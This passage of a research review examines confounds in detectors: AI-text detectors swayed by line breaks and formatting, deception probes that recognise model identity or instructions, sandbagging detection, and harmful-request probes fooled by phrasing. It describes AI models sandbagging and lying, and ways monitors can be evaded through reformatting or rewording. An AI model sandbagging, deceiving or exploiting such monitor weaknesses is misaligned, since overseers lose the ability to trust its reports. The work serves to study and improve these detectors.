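Another way to test for provenance is to have the same writer produce both true and false texts. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, did this with Grover, a news language model that came with a detector of machine-written text. They had Grover answer questions about CNN articles, and people marked the answers as true or false. The researchers then fine-tuned the detector to tell the articles with true answers from those with false ones.

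The detector was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common class. Some of this accuracy came from answer length, because longer answers were more likely to contain a mistake. A classifier that used only length reached 56%. When the true answers came from people instead of Grover, the detector's accuracy rose to 83%, since it could also use differences between human and machine writing.

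In a second experiment, they altered *New York Times* articles by deleting one "not" or "no" and adding another elsewhere. The detector distinguished altered articles from the originals with only 53% accuracy, rising to 65% with ten changes. Not every change made a statement false, so the labels were imperfect. But the detector was 95% accurate at finding articles in which a language model had written just the last sentence. It was therefore much better at detecting a single machine-written sentence than at detecting false statements.

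Style can also be a poor guide to whether human-written news is true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which stylistic features distinguished highly partisan news from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78, but identified fake news with an F1 of only 0.46.

Schuster and colleagues also asked two volunteers to judge about 100 of the articles with Grover's answers. One had only the text, like the detector, and reached an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. The other could look up the facts and reached 0.84.

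## Audits of detectors for AI-written text and for lying models

A fake-news detector should ignore who wrote a text, but an AI-text detector has to recognise that a language model wrote it. Other aspects of the text's origin can still be confounds. If a benchmark's human texts come from web pages or PDF files and its generated texts come straight from a model, the classes also differ in formatting, and a detector can learn that difference instead.

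### Line breaks in scientific abstracts

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews from six published benchmarks. They trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as text length, average word length, and the rates of punctuation marks, digits and line breaks. None of the features identified a word, so the classifier couldn't recognise topical vocabulary. They then normalised the texts and retrained the classifier. Normalising replaced line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. For comparison, they trained another classifier on word frequencies. The table gives macro-F1 scores; random guessing would score about 0.5.

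| Collection | Surface features | Surface features, normalised text | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.880 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.917 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.916 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.998 |
| SemEval-2024, peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.947 |
| COLING-2025, peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.967 |
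| IDMGSP, introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.999 |
| GPABench2, physics abstracts | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.992 |

After normalising, the retained share was between 46% and 56% on the three arXiv collections and about 94% or more on the other seven. The human arXiv abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while most of the generated ones were a single block. In SemEval-2024, every human abstract contained a double space but only 2% of the generated ones did, so checking for one would be 99% accurate. In COLING-2025, the double-space difference had nearly disappeared, but 90.6% of the human abstracts still contained line breaks, compared with 26.3% of the generated ones.

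The line breaks are a provenance confound unrelated to topic. Voznyuk and Grabovoy call this kind of difference a pipeline artefact and distinguish it from real differences in style. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, formatting hardly separates the classes, but average word length does, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy count as legitimate evidence. Topic probably doesn't explain the high word-frequency score on CHEAT, because ChatGPT wrote its abstracts from the titles and keywords of papers. But the difference in word length may be specific to this model and prompt, so a detector that relied on it could fail on another model's abstracts even though it is a real feature of ChatGPT's style.

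### Testing whether detectors use the formatting

To find out whether existing detectors rely on these formatting differences, Voznyuk and Grabovoy reformatted generated texts without changing a word:

1. Measure the line lengths, double spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes typical of the human texts in a collection, and do the same for the generated texts.
2. Reformat each generated text to match the human pattern.
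3. As a placebo, reformat it to match the pattern of the generated texts.
4. Count how many correct "AI" verdicts each version reverses, and subtract the placebo's share from the other.

On the arXiv collections, changing the formatting reversed between 42% and 58% of the correct verdicts of a widely used detector based on RoBERTa. This detector had recognised only 32% to 44% of the generated abstracts, so the reversals come from a minority that may be unusually sensitive to formatting. The paper's abstract gives 20–27% instead, which matches the drop in the detector's average score. That measure avoids the problem because it covers all the generated texts. An older detector from OpenAI depended less on formatting, and the score of a third, RADAR, which was trained to withstand paraphrasing, barely changed.

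The IDMGSP introductions are a useful control because their pattern is reversed, with line breaks in about 24% of the generated introductions and none of the human ones. On these introductions, the placebo flipped 41.8% of the RoBERTa detector's correct verdicts, while the human pattern flipped only 7.9%. The detector associated line breaks with human writing regardless of which class contained them. General sensitivity to edits couldn't explain why the effect changed direction.

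A detector can use line breaks only if its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps them. RoBERTa's tokenizer does, and after fine-tuning on the arXiv collections RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 on each. DeBERTa's tokenizer discards line breaks, and DeBERTa scored between 0.687 and 0.773. On four collections without the line-break artefact, RoBERTa scored 0.333, which is what a classifier gets by giving every text the same label, so its higher arXiv scores were not evidence that it was much better at detecting AI writing. Training on normalised arXiv abstracts raised its score on those four collections to 0.652.

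The surface-feature score closely tracked how much the RoBERTa-based detector relied on formatting, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the ten collections. It didn't predict how badly newly trained detectors did on other collections (−0.16). Ten collections are too few for precise estimates, but the second result suggests that detectors can fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to surface cues.

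### Holding the topic or the writer constant

Normalising text can remove line breaks but not topics, so *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) matches topics between human and generated texts. In one of its three German corpora, students wrote 61 chat messages, and two language models wrote 239 messages on the same topics. Each human message and all its generated counterparts are kept together in either the training set or the test set.

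Both precautions are necessary. Matching messages by topic keeps a classifier from inferring the label from the topic alone. But each topic has one human message and about four generated ones, so after a random split, a classifier that had seen the human message on a topic could infer that any other message on that topic was generated. Keeping all messages on a topic in the same split prevents this.

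Probes trained on the activations of six language models separated human from generated texts well. Classifiers that used short word sequences also did well, so topic isn't necessary for the task. The models' own answers were much worse, and often rated human texts as more likely than generated ones to be AI-written.

Matching topics didn't produce cues that worked in every genre. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, which improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on the chat messages. A probe trained on news ranked the chats in the same reversed direction. A cue can therefore be independent of topic and still depend on genre. The newspaper corpus may also contain a provenance confound, because its human articles came from one local journalist, whose habits a classifier could learn.

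Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, kept the writer constant and changed the brief. Four language models each wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks under a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief and a brief that told them to avoid typical features of machine writing. Kirichenko then scored the texts in four ways. Compared with the neutral brief, the brief to avoid machine-like features had these effects:

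| Scoring method | Change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Style index from 0 to 100 | −1.8 points | Less machine-like |
| Trained classifier's probability of AI | −9.4 percentage points | Less machine-like |
| Average surprisal under a language model | +0.114 | Less machine-like |
| Language model acting as judge, from 0 to 100 | +0.5 points | More machine-like |

The changes in the index and the judge's score are small, but the four methods' scores didn't all move in the same direction, which suggests that the methods don't measure a single quality. The strict editorial brief raised the style index by 3.3 points and the classifier's probability by 5.2 points. People who write to strict rules might therefore look more like machines, but this comparison can't establish that because it contains only generated texts. The human part of the corpus doesn't settle the question either, because strictness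 there was tied to genre.

The corpus also had 803 human texts from before 2022. A classifier given only the website or model each text came from had a median AUC of 1.000, slightly above the 0.997 of a classifier with 22 style features. A classifier with four formatting features reached 0.978, and one based on genre, the closest of these baselines to topic, reached 0.667. Provenance and format were therefore much stronger confounds than genre. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the source-only classifier typically labelled every human text from an unfamiliar website as AI-written.

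Removing the bold markers from one generated text reversed its verdict, although the words and their order stayed the same. Kirichenko's software used bold type to distinguish headings from prose before stripping out the formatting, so the edit moved some lines from the headings to the prose. It also cut the count of bold passages from 76 to zero. The probability of AI authorship fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six versions of the classifier that applied to the text. This example was extreme, and the same edit reversed an average of only 2.3% of verdicts across 60 documents. Reordering the paragraphs, a coarse kind of shuffle, reversed 5.5%, so most verdicts didn't depend on paragraph order.

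### Detectors that work on new kinds of text

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features and reached an F1 of 0.973 on one benchmark and 0.803 on another. The classifiers did much worse on text from unfamiliar domains and models, and the most influential features differed between the benchmarks. The researchers take this as a sign that the detectors often rely on dataset-specific cues. The results are consistent with that, but one benchmark draws heavily on fiction and the other on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The influential features might differ because a model's style really does vary between stories and encyclopedia entries.

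Other detectors transfer better. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) averages a language model's activations over a text and, at each layer, computes a direction that separates human from generated texts. It classifies a new text by how closely the text's activations align with these directions. On the DetectRL benchmark, the detector's F1 was above 0.92 on text from models it hadn't seen in training. On unfamiliar domains, including research abstracts, news and reviews, its F1 was 7 to 14 points higher than RoBERTa's.

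A topical shortcut is unlikely to explain such results across four different domains. A formatting cue could explain them if the whole benchmark went through the same processing, but this is less likely because the detector also transferred well between benchmarks. Reformatting the texts as Voznyuk and Grabovoy did would test for such a cue directly.

### Lie detectors that recognise the model

Deception detectors can similarly respond to where a text came from instead of whether it is deceptive. Sandbagging is a form of deception in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. It matters to developers who use such tests to decide whether a model is safe. One proposed detector turns a model's text into a vector, called an embedding, and passes it to a classifier trained on honest and deceptive text.

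In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested whether a lie detector was recognising which model wrote a text. The detector caught 89% of deceptive cases (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. It also accurately separated one model's honest texts from another's, because it had learned to recognise the models.

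Comparing the honest texts gives the most direct evidence for this explanation. The fall in recall from 89% to 2% shows that the detector is useless at its chosen threshold, but a change of model could have moved all the scores to one side of that threshold without destroying their ranking. An AUC for the same-model texts would show whether the scores still contained any information about deception.

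Lin and colleagues also tried a method, described in *Same Question, Different Lies*, that caught 67% of sandbagging cases while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. The tester asks a model the same question in several different ways. A model that lacks an ability should fail consistently, but one that is pretending has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices may be inconsistent. Recognising the model's writing style doesn't directly help, because the method compares the model's answers with one another.

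A similar confound can arise when researchers test whole models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes add-on components that make a model report behaviours it has learned. With an adapter, two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag (deliberately underperform) reported sandbagging unusually often. The paper acknowledges that these models might share a training method or response style with the sandbagging models used to train the adapter. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they had no harmless models of the same type for comparison.

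### Instructions to lie

Even when one model writes all the texts, researchers often make it lie by instructing it to. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes how researchers built several earlier probes. One group combined the same factual statements with opposing instructions to be honest or dishonest. Another told a model to be honest or deceptive, let it answer, asked it "Did you lie?", and trained a probe on its activations at that point. In both designs, a probe can score well by detecting the instruction.

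*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for this overlap. If the two instructions are equally common, a rule that predicts a lie whenever the instruction was to deceive is right at the rate

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of answers that are lies under each instruction. If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 90% of the time when told to deceive, the rule is right 92.5% of the time without using the answer at all. The paper calls a rate of 100% perfect aliasing. No score on such data can show whether a probe detects the lie or the instruction.

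DolusChat, another dataset in the stress test, pairs truthful and dishonest answers to the same instructions and messages, so the instruction can't reveal the label. The answers may still differ in length or wording, as the true and false answers in TruthfulQA do.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt used in training, the opening instructions given to the model. This could mean that the probes learned the prompts instead of deception, but the paper's preferred explanation is that there are several kinds of deception and different prompts help to detect different kinds. Choosing the best probe for each kind improved AUC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The larger gain is an optimistic estimate, because the researchers chose those probes after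 seeing how they performed.

Some probes have worked beyond the situations they were trained on. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on instructed honesty and dishonesty and on role-playing scenarios, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information. They reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. A probe that only recognised the wording of its training instructions couldn't score this well on those cases.

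Researchers at Anthropic found weaker transfer when they fine-tuned models to report whether they had lied, using lies the models had told in 12 settings. AUC was 0.95 on familiar types of lie and between 0.70 and 0.75 on new ones, so the detectors retained 44% to 56% of their advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5). Some of what they learned therefore applied to other lies, but much of their performance depended on the type of lie.

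### Should a lie detector ignore what the model writes?

A model's system prompt and written reasoning can both reveal that it is about to deceive. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) reports that filtering out such text lowered probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The probes were designed to detect sandbagging, flattery of the user and bias.

They also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the bias probe had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and the sandbagging probe had an AUC of 0.51, compared with 0.89. The retained shares of above-chance AUC are 33% and 3%, although these models were also trained differently from the original ones.

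Whether the lost evidence was legitimate depends on where it came from. If a model writes in its reasoning that it will give a wrong answer on purpose, a monitor should use that. But a system prompt that orders the model to sandbag may be there only because the experimenters needed examples, and a model that sandbags without being told to would have no such prompt.

A program that reads the text could find a written confession without access to the model's activations. The main reason to use a probe is that it might detect deception that the text doesn't reveal, and the filtered score is the better estimate of how well it does so. But a company that only wants to catch as many cases as possible should use the textual evidence, provided it will also be available in deployment.

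### Removing the confound and the label together

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. It used 250 tasks from each of three datasets: logic problems for deduction, science questions for induction, and requests for the best explanation of two observations for abduction. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, compared with 33.3% by chance.

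Each kind of reasoning came from a different dataset, so a probe that recognised the datasets would have made the same predictions as one that recognised the kinds of reasoning. The confound is partly topic, because one dataset consists of science questions, and partly format, because the abductive tasks have two answer options and the others have four.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the confound. They used regression to predict each activation from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on the residuals scored about 33.5%, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

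The test can't support this conclusion, because the dataset and the label are the same variable. Suppose one activation averages 2 on deductive tasks, 5 on inductive tasks and 9 on abductive ones. A regression that knows the dataset predicts these averages, and subtracting them leaves an average of zero for all three. A linear probe can't use what remains. Let rᵢ be the remainder for task i, let yᵢₖ be 1 if the task belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and let pₖ be the share of tasks in that class. When all the probe's weights are zero, the slope of its training loss is proportional to

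Σᵢ (pₖ − yᵢₖ) rᵢ

The remainders add up to zero within each class, so this sum is zero too. The best-fitting weights are therefore zero, and the probe gives every task the same answer. Its accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen had represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. This result is exact for ordinary regression and approximate for the version that Sahoo and colleagues used, which shrinks the predictions slightly.

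They acknowledge that removing the dataset's identity may have removed real signal, and suggest removing only the option count and response length. The number of options can't be the whole explanation, because their probe was still nearly perfect on the two datasets with four options. Their separate test of option count must have gone wrong. It gave 33.3% accuracy, but a rule that labelled all two-option tasks abductive and guessed between the other classes would be right 66.7% of the time.

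The model's written reasoning matched the intended kind 42.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model reasons in much the same way on all three datasets, because the match rate depends on how well the study's short descriptions captured each kind. The study does show that 100% accuracy was no evidence of separate representations. Testing for them would require a dataset with several kinds of reasoning in the same format and on the same topics.

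*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* comes closer to such a design. Researchers had used probes to argue that language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, but test questions usually have a distinctive format. The paper combines four datasets with rewritten prompts to partly control for format and genre. The probes responded mainly to benchmarks' structured format and didn't generalise across free-form prompts.

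Cases where two explanations make different predictions are also useful. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a probe for whether a piece of reasoning is valid. The probe was highly accurate on ordinary cases but at or below chance on cases where the model had accepted flawed reasoning. It may have detected whether the model judged the reasoning valid, rather than whether it was. The researchers had also trained probes on random labels, and accuracy dropped to chance. They took this as proof that the original probes weren't learning spurious correlations, but an ordinary permutation test like this one can't rule out confounds.

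### Probes for harmful requests

Companies want to detect requests for help with crimes or weapons before a model answers. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets. A Naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Vocabulary and common phrases are therefore nearly enough to classify the requests in these datasets. The comparison doesn't show that the probes used the same cues, and vocabulary is partly legitimate evidence, since a request's topic helps determine whether it is harmful.

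On two new datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, the probes detected only 0% to 43% of harmful requests, though they correctly classified 79% to 95% of ordinary requests from a third. One possible reason is grammatical form, since the harmful training examples were mostly questions, while AdvBench and the ordinary training examples consist mostly of commands.

To test how form affected the probes, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This is good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, because none of the rewritten requests asked for anything harmful. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests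 would show whether the probes could still detect harmful content in a different form.

Individual words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUC of similar probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. An AUC that far below chance means that the probes almost always ranked harmless requests as more suspicious than harmful ones. The paper calls this a collapse, but the altered requests still contained plenty of information that pointed the probes in the wrong direction. The paper also compares harmful and harmless requests that share their vocabulary, which is a stricter test because the words reveal less about the label.

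Training on more varied data gives better results. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 datasets and always tested probes on one left out of training. On HarmBench, their basic probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of about 0.81, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model had recognised only 7.5% and 29% of requests. Both results can be true, because AUC measures ranking and the recognition rate depends on a threshold, but David and Fomin's probes were also trained on many more datasets.

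Telling the model to classify the request, and then reading its activations, raised the AUC on HarmBench to about 0.91. An instruction to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well on average as one that named "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement didn't come from putting words associated with attacks into the prompt.

David and Fomin also cite an earlier study by Fomin, in which probes had AUCs 8 to 16 points lower on new datasets than on familiar ones. Fomin looked for shortcuts, meaning features of the activations that identified particular datasets, and found that they did not cause the gap.

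Differences between the source datasets may still inflate the transfer scores. David and Fomin ranked the harmful requests from each dataset against one shared pool of harmless ones. Five of the nine datasets with harmful requests contained no harmless ones, so their harmful requests were compared only with harmless requests from other datasets. Harmless requests in the same form as the harmful ones, like those Wang and colleagues made, would provide a harder test.
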